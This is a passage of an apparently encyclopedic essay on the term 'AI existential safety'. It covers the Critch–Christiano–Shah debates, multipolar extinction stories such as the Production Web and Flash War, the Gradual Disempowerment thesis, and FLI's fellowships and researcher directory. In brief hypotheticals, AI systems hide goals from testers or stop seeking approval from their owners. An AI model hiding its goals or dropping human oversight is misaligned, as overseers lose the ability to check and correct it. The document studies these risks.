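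In a comment on Critch's post, the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that many of these demands would be unjust and do little for existential safety. Established companies can "capture" a regulator, making the rules lenient for them and strict for new competitors, and people who know little about an activity can regulate it badly. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for establishing that the public could control how companies use data. Filan replied that the European Union was not the same as the people of Europe, and that one should ask whether the new form of control was good.

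Filan conceded that giving more people a say would probably reduce the risk of extinction, even if it led to bad rules on other subjects. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may be less biased than a company's own staff about the dangers of its technology. Critch answered that he valued the GDPR for starting a process that people could improve, and fairness research because people fight less when things are fairer. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Filan's objection does not refute Critch's strategy, but researchers who follow that strategy have to make political judgements as well as technical ones.

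Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who edited a newsletter on alignment, used Critch's strategy to defend the research that Critch had rated lowest. If the public demanded that AI systems never trick people into thinking they are human, engineers would first have to decide which behaviour counts as tricking someone. They would then have to train the system to avoid that behaviour, which they could do with methods from preference learning, and make sure it still does so in unfamiliar situations, which requires robustness. Shah expected this combination to be one of the best ways of meeting governance demands.

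Shah's example suggests that the gap between the scores was too large, at least if researchers apply preference learning to what the public wants and not just to what sells. Critch could reply that industry will do this work without encouragement, but he expected industry to take up interpretability too and still gave it 8 for helpfulness.

### Christiano's case for alignment

Critch saw two ways alignment research might help humanity survive. It could serve as a metaphor for making AI technology as a whole compatible with human existence, or people could use it to control powerful AI built to make the world safer. He thought the metaphor hid the complications of many systems interacting, and that the second approach amounted to taking over the world.

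Christiano replied that this missed the standard argument, which is that alignment research reduces risk directly. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Alignment research helps developers control what their systems are trying to do, which makes them less likely to build such systems. The argument doesn't require anyone to take over the world or assume that alignment would solve every other problem. Christiano also opposed plans to take over the world, but pointed out that aligned AI could help people negotiate or draft agreements.

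Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what happens when reliability becomes easier to achieve. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so reliability research brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so they would use the research to release systems that are more reliable and perhaps a little slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. Critch's assumption seems most plausible where customers or regulators set a clear standard, and least plausible for dangers that a company's customers wouldn't notice.

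Christiano then asked why existing institutions could not manage many aligned systems. He argued that a method that aligns AI with one person can also align it with an organisation, so companies and governments could use it, and that AI systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that the world would still have many important problems, but thought the obvious response was to improve the institutions and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job.

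Critch replied in 2021 that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to act doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and might only speed it towards a destructive outcome. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. He thought other people should be able to see what a system is doing, and that it is beneficial and fair, because otherwise its owners' rivals would distrust it and compete harder. Critch thought such features were necessary to get existential risk below about 3% or 1%. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

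In the example of the 100 companies, Christiano's aligned systems could propose an agreement, draft its terms and look for cheats. But a company that wanted to cheat could use its own aligned system to hide what it was doing. Alignment would make people better at both cheating and detecting it, so its effect on cooperation depends on which becomes easier. Critch's proposal to build systems that outsiders can inspect would make detection easier without helping cheats as much. This is a good argument for interpretability, but it is no reason to think that alignment is unhelpful.

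Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, distinguished aligning one AI system with one user ("atomic" alignment) from aligning all AI systems with society ("social" alignment). If atomic alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If only social alignment falls behind, a small minority might take absolute power and abuse it, or rival factions might go to war. Kosoy thought the first outcome was arguably worse, and wasn't convinced that social alignment should be the main focus. Under the definition of existential safety in ARCHES, the difference between the two outcomes is larger still, because people can survive under a tyranny.

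### Shah's and Krueger's assessments

Shah reviewed ARCHES in June 2020, in issue 103 of the Alignment Newsletter. He loved how directly it stated its goal, but found the human fragility argument tricky when applied to generally intelligent AI. He reasoned that humans change the environment enormously, yet could easily preserve deer habitats if they wanted to. A generally intelligent AI should likewise be able to keep humans alive, so what matters is whether it would want to. Shah thought humans would probably be fine if developers built AI that tried to do what humanity wants.

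If many AI systems each serve their own user and the users want incompatible things, nobody may be aiming at the combined result. Shah thought the overall system's goals would then seem more "random", making extinction more likely. This supports Critch's claim that aligned systems could be dangerous together. However, people with conflicting aims still mostly want air and water, so their conflicts need not push the world in a truly random direction.

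After Critch's interview, Shah compared the two kinds of work in the Alignment Newsletter. He estimated a 10% chance that a failure of intent alignment would cause an existential catastrophe if longtermists did nothing about it, and was inclined to give the dangers of many interacting systems a similar probability. Critch thought those dangers were far greater, but Shah disagreed because he expected governments, regulators and national security agencies to already be trying to prevent anything that could plausibly cause extinction.

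Shah estimated that the effective altruism movement put roughly 10 to 100 times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and problems with multiple systems. That favoured Critch's side, since another person can usually contribute more where few are working. But Shah expected a given amount of work to achieve more in alignment, which he saw as a single technical problem with less uncertainty about what to do. He also noted that people had mostly dealt with comparable social problems through laws and institutions, without much technical research. He was "pretty uncertain" which area to recommend to someone with technical skills.

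Critch's co-author on ARCHES, presumably Krueger, didn't share his low rating for alignment research. In one reply, he said he didn't expect economic incentives to solve alignment "well-enough, soon enough", even for one person and one system. Shah said his own 10% came from this concern. Someone can believe that aligned AI would not be enough for survival and still think that alignment is neglected.

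### Stories of multipolar failure

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told several concrete stories of extinction, which his November post had lacked. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful AI-equipped actors instead of one. In each story humanity dies out, but no single person or AI system is responsible.

The best known scenario is the Production Web, which fills in details of the machine economy from ARCHES. Software companies sell "management assistants" that turn out to be able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use them fall behind, and the most automated ones come to form a self-sufficient economy. These companies sell cheap goods and give their former workers generous retirement packages, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people are sure that the companies are a threat,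 they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks automate and keep up. All end the same way, because competition keeps replacing slow producers with faster ones. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Critch thought it might similarly be easier to reduce competitive pressure across society than to fix one company at a time, though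 he wanted people to do both.

The story is less convincing as evidence that aligned AI would not be enough. Critch wrote that the companies' real objectives were "large and opaque networks of parameters", tuned to produce productive business practices, that turned out to be misaligned with human survival. That sounds like an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano's argument about institutions applies here too. If a company's AI managers were really trying to benefit its shareholders, they would warn the shareholders that the air was running out and seek an agreement with other companies to prevent it.

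The story is more plausible if each board gives up control deliberately. One board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval because its rivals' systems no longer ask. The board gets the speed it wanted, but would prefer that all the boards slow down. This is the 100-company problem repeated in small steps. But it isn't clear that a system is still aligned once it has stopped checking what its owners want, so the two sides may partly be describing the same failure in different words. Critch also has to explain why governments, which have their own AI advisers and whose officials would die too, don't intervene while they still can.

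In another story, the Flash War, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and arrange to retaliate with everything they have if it reports an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, without any drift in anyone's goals. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another, people receive the false report and follow their orders. Better AI would make the error less likely, but an error leads to extinction because of the countries' policy of answering threats with threats. This is a stronger example than the Production Web of a danger from the relationship between the systems' owners, although it depends on a system failing at its job.

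### From accountability to gradual disempowerment

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, made accountability the basis of a classification of AI's harms to society. They observed that most research on such risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system. Their taxonomy works like the fault trees that safety engineers use, and asks who created the technology and what they expected or intended:

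1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is mainly accountable for the technology.
2. "Bigger than expected": its creators did not expect a major effect on society.
3. "Worse than expected": they expected a major effect, but not a substantial risk of harm.
4. Wilful indifference: they anticipated the harm and went ahead for profit or influence.
5. Criminal weaponisation: criminals built it to do harm.
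6. State weaponisation: a government did.

Diffusion of responsibility is the type that matters most for the externality argument. One example is an algorithm that predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested. Employers turn away applicants it rates as risky, some of those applicants steal because they can't find work, and police who use the same algorithm arrest more of the unemployed. The new arrests seem to confirm the predictions. The algorithm may do what each user wants, but the users together create the crime they were trying to avoid.

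Critch and Russell also revised the Production Web. Instead of aiming simply at production, the companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes it more plausible that the companies were aligned with their owners at the start. The ending is also less certain. People might shut the web down but endure decades of hardship and possibly famine, fight the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

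Critch and Russell pointed to oil companies, which have interfered with their own regulation, to make it plausible that an industry could become so hard to stop. They also described ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and must protect the trees to survive. Both examples show how dependence can make something hard to stop, but neither is an example of something that kills everyone who depends on it.

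Critch and Russell acknowledged that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own taxonomy, *TASRA*, covers much more than extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that *TASRA* doesn't explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of everyone. Although the Production Web may end in omnicide, *TASRA* doesn't classify harms by whether anybody survives.

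*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger, developed a broader version of the argument. The paper argues that even gradual improvements in AI, without AI systems plotting together to take power, could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its future. It also argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

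Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they would collapse if people's basic needs went unmet for long. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, they argue, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

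According to "Gradual Disempowerment", household spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. If AI replaces most labour, that income will by default stop going mainly to workers, who will then have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers will also have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. People may even stop training for jobs that AI can't yet do but that they expect it to take, which speeds up the change.

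This is a better argument than the Production Web against relying on aligned AI, because it doesn't depend on a company turning against its owners. A government that replaced officials with obedient machines to save money could stop depending on the public. But the outcome may be milder. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state benefits while losing their share of economic influence. Only in absolute disempowerment do they struggle to get food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but not in the sense used in ARCHES.

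The meaning of "alignment" has also changed. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for how well any system, including a whole economy, satisfies what people want, a wider meaning that Critch had preferred to avoid. A world fully aligned in this sense could hardly disempower humanity, so their disagreement with someone who thinks alignment is enough may be partly about the word's definition. But they do deny that aligning each AI system with its designers would also align society.

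*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume explicitly or implicitly that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weak point, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, a financial crisis or a change of government long before people lost the ability to respond. Any of these might slow AI down. But a crisis protects people only if they use it to regain control, and a government might instead respond by automating its police.

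### The empirical questions

Critch expected companies to solve alignment without outside help because it is profitable, but Krueger did not. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into making AI follow instructions, but employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were reported in November 2026 to fear that their strongest unreleased models were too unsafe to release. So far, this favours Krueger's view and weakens the case for moving researchers away from alignment, whether or not alignment would be enough for human survival.

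The dispute also depends on how much a company or country gains by neglecting people. Suppose two machine economies grow in proportion to the share of output they reinvest. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1% on keeping humans safe and comfortable. When the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown about 930-fold. If looking after humans costs 30%, the second has grown only about 126-fold, and its rival may be able to dominate it. Critch's fear of competition is much more convincing if the cost is high. Even a low cost might matter, though, if human approval slows every decision and a few decisions are enough to win a war or capture a market.

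The sides also disagree about how well institutions cope with new dangers. In his exchange with the ARCHES author, Shah pointed out that American institutions provide water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war. The author replied that institutions were failing on climate change, and Shah accepted that this counted against his view, though not very strongly. Nuclear war would kill the leaders who started it, while much of the harm from a country's emissions falls on foreigners and later generations. Nuclear war is therefore the better guide if leaders see AI as a threat to their own lives, and climate change is the better guide if the danger builds up slowly and each country's contribution seems small.

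How fast AI improves could matter more than either comparison. Shah said that basically all his arguments for expecting things to go well assumed no huge, sudden jump in intelligence. Aligned AI might help governments react faster, but they would still have to agree on what to do, and Critch and Shah never settled how much technical research could help them agree.

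## The Future of Life Institute's fellowships and researcher directory

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began offering fellowships only for "AI existential safety" research. Critch, Christiano and Shah disagreed about which research would help humanity survive, but FLI had to decide which projects to fund. It wrote a definition so that applicants and reviewers would know what qualified.

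### From "AI Safety" to "AI Existential Safety"

FLI had funded AI research before it adopted the term. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said on the podcast AXRP that FLI started out as a more academic group and in 2015 paid for the first grants in technical AI safety research.

Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, and supporters of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency funded the fellowships. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, announced that their gifts would pay for a multi-year, $25 million programme on existential risk. The programme had four areas. Three were about international cooperation, such as avoiding arms races that would damage it. The fourth was reducing existential risk directly, for example by aligning powerful AI with humanity's interests.

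At that point FLI was planning a "Postdoctoral Fellowship for AI Safety". By the time it invited applications in September, FLI had changed "AI Safety" to "AI Existential Safety", which made it clearer that the fellowship did not cover work on problems such as car crashes. Daniel Filan, who had argued with Critch about regulation in the comments on Critch's 2020 post, was on FLI's grants team that autumn (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). At least one person working on the fellowships therefore knew Critch's case for the term, though this doesn't show who chose it.

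The term was still unfamiliar in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* that year put it in quotation marks and explained it as "things that are aimed at reducing existential risk from AI", even though this was Critch's own centre and had announced ARCHES sixteen months earlier.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not require existential safety research of everyone it funded. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists four new fellows in AI existential safety. It also lists $1,858,000 for the research group FAR AI, for work it describes as "AI safety", and $1,401,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests models for dangerous abilities. FLI did not always use the term "existential safety" for the fellowships either. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI's leaders wrote that the programme was building "the technical AI safety field".

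### The written definition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers two kinds of research. One is analysis of the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which types of research could minimise the risk. FLI gives two examples:

- setting out a group of technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk from AI, or arguing that an existing group of problems is misguided
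- specifying properties of AI systems that make an existential catastrophe significantly more or less likely, and ways to measure those properties

ARCHES would fit the first example, and so would Critch's post arguing that most alignment research was unhelpful. Applicants don't have to share FLI's views about where the danger lies. But the words "most probable" could exclude research on remote possibilities, and people disagree about which possibilities are remote. A reviewer who found the Production Web far-fetched might reject a proposal that Critch would have ranked first.

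The other kind is technical research that could, if successful, assist humanity in reducing existential risk from AI to "extremely low levels". The words "if successful" allow for projects that will probably fail, and "assist" allows for projects that would not be enough by themselves. Suppose, roughly as Shah estimated, that failures of intent alignment and the dangers of many interacting systems each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and solving intent alignment completely would still leave 10%. Few people would call 10% extremely low, but the research would still qualify because it would have helped reduce the risk.

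FLI gives no number for "extremely low". The phrase probably matters most for methods that can only help a little, such as a safety test that catches the clumsier kinds of deception and will stop working as models improve. Someone proposing such a test would need to explain how it could help remove nearly all of the risk.

FLI gives five examples of technical research:

- interpretability and verification, to the extent that they help people analyse whether a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations could cause an existential catastrophe
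- giving AI systems objectives that don't encourage dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources
- developing formal theories of advanced AI, to the extent that these help predict and reduce existential catastrophes
- protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks that threaten its integrity
- solving problems that research of the first kind has identified as important, or building benchmarks for them

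FLI uses "existential" in Bostrom's broad sense, whereas ARCHES counted only extinction. A student could therefore apply to FLI to work on stopping AI from making a dictatorship permanent, without having to show that the dictatorship would kill anyone.

In another way, the definition is narrower than ARCHES. Almost anyone would call work on objectives alignment research, and interpretability, verification and formal theories are largely ways to check whether a system is aligned or to make it so. Cybersecurity is the exception, because someone who steals an aligned system can still misuse it. None of the examples covers several people sharing control of an AI system, companies racing each other, or harm from the interaction of products that each work as intended. ARCHES had nine research directions involving several human stakeholders. The last of FLI's examples could include such topics,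 but the applicant has to argue that they are important, whereas someone working on deception can cite the list.

### What does not automatically count

FLI also says that two kinds of research do not automatically count as AI existential safety research. One is work on smaller catastrophes, such as preventing self-driving car collisions or racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending. The other is work that makes AI more competent in general, for instance at generating images or pursuing objectives with incomplete information. Either can still qualify if it is part of what FLI calls a "coherent plan" for extending the work and using it to minimize existential risk. On the fellowship pages, FLI adds that it considers work on the smaller catastrophes valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Critch had hoped people would talk about such work in roughly this way, without suggesting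 that it isn't really safety research.

Critch might have disagreed about where to draw the line, though, because he had rated fairness research as far more helpful to existential safety than preference learning. Under FLI's definition, a student working on preference learning can easily fit the project under objectives, but one studying racial bias in sentencing is not covered by default and has to present a plan.

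Three invented proposals illustrate the rules. In the first, Ana wants to train small language models to hide a goal from testers, then look for traces of that goal in the models' internal activity. She will check whether her method still works in situations unlike those used in training. Her proposal qualifies because it combines FLI's interpretability example with its concern about deception.

Ben wants to combine camera and radar data so that delivery robots hit fewer pedestrians. His work might save more lives in the next ten years than Ana's, but no delivery robot could end civilisation, and better perception mainly makes the robots more competent. He has no plan to apply it to anything larger, so FLI would turn him down.

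Chloe wants to teach AI agents that represent rival companies to make and keep agreements about a shared water supply. If her aim is better water management, she is improving the agents' general competence and fails too. Suppose instead she argues that competition between AI developers is one of the most likely routes to catastrophe, and that the same techniques could let developers check whether a rival was keeping to an agreed limit on dangerous training. If she also plans to test whether her agents cheat when they would gain from it, she has a good case, even though her first-year experiments might be the same.

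Chloe's case resembles the test in ARCHES, where the purpose of research mattered more than its subject. This standard allows useful work from unexpected fields, but it also favors applicants who write persuasively. FLI doesn't define a "coherent plan", and applicants can add a final paragraph about superintelligence to almost any proposal. Reviewers have to judge whether the applicant would follow the plan.

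In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger discussed how each research direction might do harm, whereas FLI's definition covers only what the research could achieve if it succeeded. Ana's models are deceptive by design, and someone could use her results to train models that hide their goals better, but the definition doesn't require her to consider this.

### The terms of the fellowships

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, FLI pays a PhD fellow's tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. Fellows at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada also get a stipend of $40,000 a year, and there is a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. Shortlisted applicants can claim back the application fees for up to five PhD programmes. At first FLI wanted only people about to start a PhD, but it soon admitted existing students who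 had no other funding for this kind of research.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year, plus the same research fund. They last up to three years, and in the early rounds FLI renewed them each year if the fellow's progress report was satisfactory. According to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* notice, applicants must also find a mentor, usually a professor, who commits in writing to supporting their existential safety research. The mentor therefore has to accept that description of the work too, at least formally.

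The first round attracted almost 100 applications from 18 countries. A panel of 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, according to Jones's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022). FLI and Open Philanthropy each paid half the cost of funding five of the PhD students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Open Philanthropy had selected them partly for their interest in making the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" central to their research. FLI funded these students under the heading of existential safety and Open Philanthropy funded them without it, which suggests that the new name did not call for a new kind of student.

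Later classes were much smaller.

| Year of first award | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

The table counts Yawen Duan in the class of 2023. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed Duan in that class, at Cambridge. By October, it had moved the entry to the class of 2026, at Oxford.

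The decline doesn't seem to come from a lack of good candidates. One researcher who helped review PhD applications wrote that most were outstanding, and that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards. The reviewer also noticed that most of the applications came from a handful of universities. The reviewer saw only a share of one round's applications, but FLI's choices show a similar pattern. Six of its 17 PhD fellows are at Berkeley, and the rest are spread over eight other institutions. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) had advertised a global programme with no geographic limits, but every PhD fellow went to an institution in North America or Europe.

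### The pledge about AI companies

FLI wants existential safety researchers to be "free from financial conflicts of interest". By 2026, it required every new fellow to confirm that they knew FLI's view that joining some AI companies, "even on a safety team", does humanity more harm than good. The view applies to companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

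Fellows may still work there, but anyone who takes such a job within two years of finishing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. The pledge sets no end date for the donations.

The pledge may not have been required from the start. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, mmfli's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the round that closed in January 2024, set out the payments and deadlines but mentioned no pledge.

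The pledge gives students a reason to stay independent. Someone who hopes to work for OpenAI next year may hesitate to publish a paper that embarrasses it. But it also discourages people who know how to find dangerous behaviour from working at the companies with the most powerful models, and some tests need access that a university doesn't have.

The pledge also fits awkwardly with the definition. A fellow who improves alignment techniques at Berkeley is doing existential safety research, but FLI thinks the same person doing the same work at Anthropic would make things worse. The two views are compatible if the harm comes from giving a company talent and credibility. But if the harm comes from the techniques themselves, which Critch feared would let companies release powerful products sooner, the pledge does little to prevent it, because companies can read a fellow's papers for free.

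### What the fellows study

Jones listed a research topic for each member of the first class. Open Philanthropy described the five students it shared with FLI at greater length, which helps show how many of these topics people would also call alignment.

| Fellow | Topic in 2022 | Also alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Jenner | Aligning even very powerful AI with human values | Yes, in FLI's own description |
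| Alexander Pan | Alignment, resistance to attacks, detecting anomalies | Yes, in FLI's own description |
| Usman Anwar | Learning constraints, limiting an AI system's impact | Yes, in Open Philanthropy's description |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | Safe reinforcement learning | Yes, in Open Philanthropy's description |
| Zhijing Jin | Language technology for social good, causality | Yes, in Open Philanthropy's description |
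| Johannes Treutlein | Whether a model's objectives stay the same in new situations | Yes, by subject |
| Stephen Casper | Interpretable and robust AI | On a broad definition |
| Erik Jones | Robustness of future systems | On a broad definition |
| Nisan Stiennon | The theory of agents | On a broad definition |

Six of the nine topics therefore count as alignment on a fairly strict reading. The other three also count if alignment includes succeeding at what people want, because a system that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions doesn't succeed. Nobody in the class listed shared control, regulation or competition between companies as a main topic, though Open Philanthropy mentioned Anwar's interest in AI systems that cooperate.

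Whether Jin's research appears to count as AI existential safety depends heavily on how it is described. FLI described it as "promoting NLP for social good" (NLP is natural language processing), which sounds like the beneficial but non-existential work that doesn't automatically count. Open Philanthropy described it as making language models more robust and explainable, and getting them to match human values, which it called inner and outer alignment.

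Later fellows have stayed close to this. Jared Moore of Stanford, from the class of 2025, proposes "homing in on value alignment" by working out what people mean by "value" and "alignment". He has been measuring how far language models agree with humans about moral disputes. He wants to reduce both the risks from possible rogue agents and the "everyday havoc" from systems people don't understand, so he separates existential from ordinary safety less strictly than the fellowship's name implies.

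FLI lists 15 papers among the PhD programme's results. Casper, Chen and Anwar worked together on one about the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Duan contributed to a survey of AI alignment. Eleven of the 15 come from Jin's group and are on a wider range of topics, including political bias and human rights. Two of these examine whether AI agents cooperate or take advantage of each other when they share something. This is close to the problem of the 100 companies, where each gains by doing something that harms them all, so fellows did study some of the questions that FLI's examples leave out.

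The list is poor evidence of what the fellowships achieved. One of the papers was presented at a conference in 2022, the year Jin's fellowship began, so she had probably done much of the work before then. Most of the first class had won places at leading universities, and five had a second funder, so some would surely have done similar research without FLI. The programme probably mattered most to students whose department would otherwise have paid them to work on something else, but FLI hasn't published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it rejected.

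### A separate fellowship for governance

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does fund work on governments and competition, but under another name, the *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. These support research on reducing the risks of rivalry between the two countries, including races in which they cut corners on safety. They have the same stipend and tuition terms as the technical PhD fellowships, and FLI lists five fellows from the classes of 2025 and 2026. Fellows might study whether lessons from nuclear cooperation apply to AI, or which kinds of AI would be too hard to cover in an arms control agreement because nobody can tell military systems from civilian ones.

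ARCHES had treated unsafe development races as one of the conditions that make extinction more likely, so this research could reasonably come under existential safety. An analysis of how a race might end in catastrophe could even meet FLI's definition, because the first kind of research doesn't have to be technical. A study of which treaty would prevent the race is harder to fit under that definition. FLI made governance easier to fund by creating a separate programme, but this also made "existential safety" look more like a name for technical work, which Krueger thought unlikely to be decisive.

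### No new round in 2026

The last PhD fellowship round closed on 21 November 2025, and the last postdoctoral round closed on 5 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists no postdoctoral fellow from that round. On its *Fellowships* page, FLI announces that it will take no applications in the fall of 2026 for its governance fellowship or its two existential safety fellowships while it reassesses the programme's direction. It gives no date for their return.

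FLI has not said what prompted the pause. The pause does not appear to affect current fellows, since FLI had committed to supporting the 2023 fellows throughout their studies. The newest PhD fellows have five years of funding, so they could be doing research under the name "existential safety" until about 2031, even if FLI never appoints another fellow.

### The AI Existential Safety Community

FLI launched a directory of researchers together with the fellowships. Professors and early-career researchers can apply to join, and fellows become members automatically. FLI says members can attend meetings, take part in an online community and apply for travel support. It also tells fellowship applicants to look for a mentor in the directory, and invites professors to join if they are interested in "free funding for grad students or postdocs".

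The researcher who reviewed PhD applications also praised the directory. Before it existed, people looking for academics in the field had to rely on spreadsheets that were hard to find and didn't make clear whether the people listed wanted to be known for such work. The directory helped researchers who lived far from the main centres. The reviewer met the statistician Victor Veitch through it, and they applied for a couple of postdoctoral grants together, although the reviewer later postponed the plan. The reviewer also thought that a public list of academics gave the subject a better reputation. The introduction to Veitch is good evidence that the directory can bring people together, but the effect on reputation is only the impression of someone who already supported the cause.

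In April 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page listed 34 faculty members and 50 other researchers. The faculty list had grown to 63 people by September 2026 and 64 by November. The newest was Fazl Barez of Oxford, who had been among the other researchers in 2024. Jin is also on the faculty list, as an assistant professor at Toronto, so at least one of the first class of fellows is now a potential mentor. The directory was meant to support the fellowships, and it still includes advice to use it to find a mentor for an application, although applications are currently closed.

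The number of faculty members nearly doubled in two and a half years, partly because people stay on the list. All 34 of those listed in April 2024 were still there in November 2026. They may all still have been interested, but FLI doesn't seem to check the entries often. For instance, it lists Krueger at Cambridge, whereas Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page lists him at the Université de Montréal. An old entry may therefore describe what someone thought and did several years ago.

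### Why members say they care

In each profile, the researcher explains why they care about AI existential safety and which of their research interests are relevant to it. Researchers differ a great deal in how much danger they assume when explaining why they care.

Lucy Farnik of the University of Bristol considers AI by far the most likely cause of human extinction in the near future. Farnik had planned to earn money and give it away, but changed careers after reading *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The field also appealed to Farnik because it was so small that one person could make a big difference. Kaylene Stocking of Berkeley isn't sure that existential risk from AI will be a problem even several lifetimes from now. Stocking argues that people should start thinking about it early because nobody knows how fast AI will progress. She adds that the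 subject suits her skills better than other existential risks do.

Some members avoid forecasting. Samuel Albanie of Cambridge reasons that if physics doesn't prevent further progress, it is prudent to ask what will happen if progress continues. Samuel Bowman of New York University expects people to keep using AI in higher-stakes situations, even if nobody has conclusively shown it to be robust, which could lead to "potentially catastrophic accidents". He doesn't mention extinction, and his concern would have fit under what Amodei and colleagues called "AI safety" in 2016.

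Other researchers' concerns go beyond extinction. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville says he cares about existential safety "for very selfish reasons", because he doesn't want AI to harm him, his family, his country or the rest of a long list that ends with the multiverse. He also wants to prevent suffering risks, which Critch distinguished from existential safety in his 2020 interview. In another of the institute's profiles, a philosopher at the University of Toronto includes the possibility of conscious AI and AI's effects on how people remember things and make decisions.

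People's backgrounds also affect what they think should be done. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech spent 13 years on safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. He wants AI developers to adopt methods from that industry, such as investigating incidents and writing a structured case that a system is safe. Critch had worked hard to distinguish existential safety from car safety, but Mylius thinks the methods apply to AI too. Tammy Mackenzie, who came from climate and human rights advocacy, sees parallels with that work. Krueger calls the danger "an unprecedented global coordination challenge" and lists prepotent AI among the things humanity is unprepared for.

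These members don't share an estimate of the risk, a date or a list of the outcomes they want to prevent, and FLI doesn't ask them to. It assumes that they care, and they can answer its question without saying how likely they think extinction is or how much of their time they spend on preventing it. Membership therefore doesn't show that all 64 professors expect an AI catastrophe.

Professors also have practical reasons to join. A listing requires little more than two short answers, and it might bring them a student whose tuition and stipend FLI would pay. This doesn't make their answers insincere, since many of them wouldn't want such a student unless the subject interested them. But a professor who does one relevant project a year looks the same in the directory as one who works on nothing else. The second answer is usually more informative than the first. Bowman, for example, says that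 his group works on testing language models and collecting human feedback, and offers to help supervise students who are worried about the risks but want to use other methods. That offer commits him to some work if a student accepts it.

A listing shows that someone was willing to put their own name, and usually their university's, on a public page about AI existential safety. Some machine learning researchers were still dismissing the subject in 2020, so joining soon after the launch might have hurt a young academic's credibility. Joining in 2026, when 63 other professors were already on the page, took less courage and is weaker evidence of how strongly a person feels about the subject.

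## How far academics adopted the term

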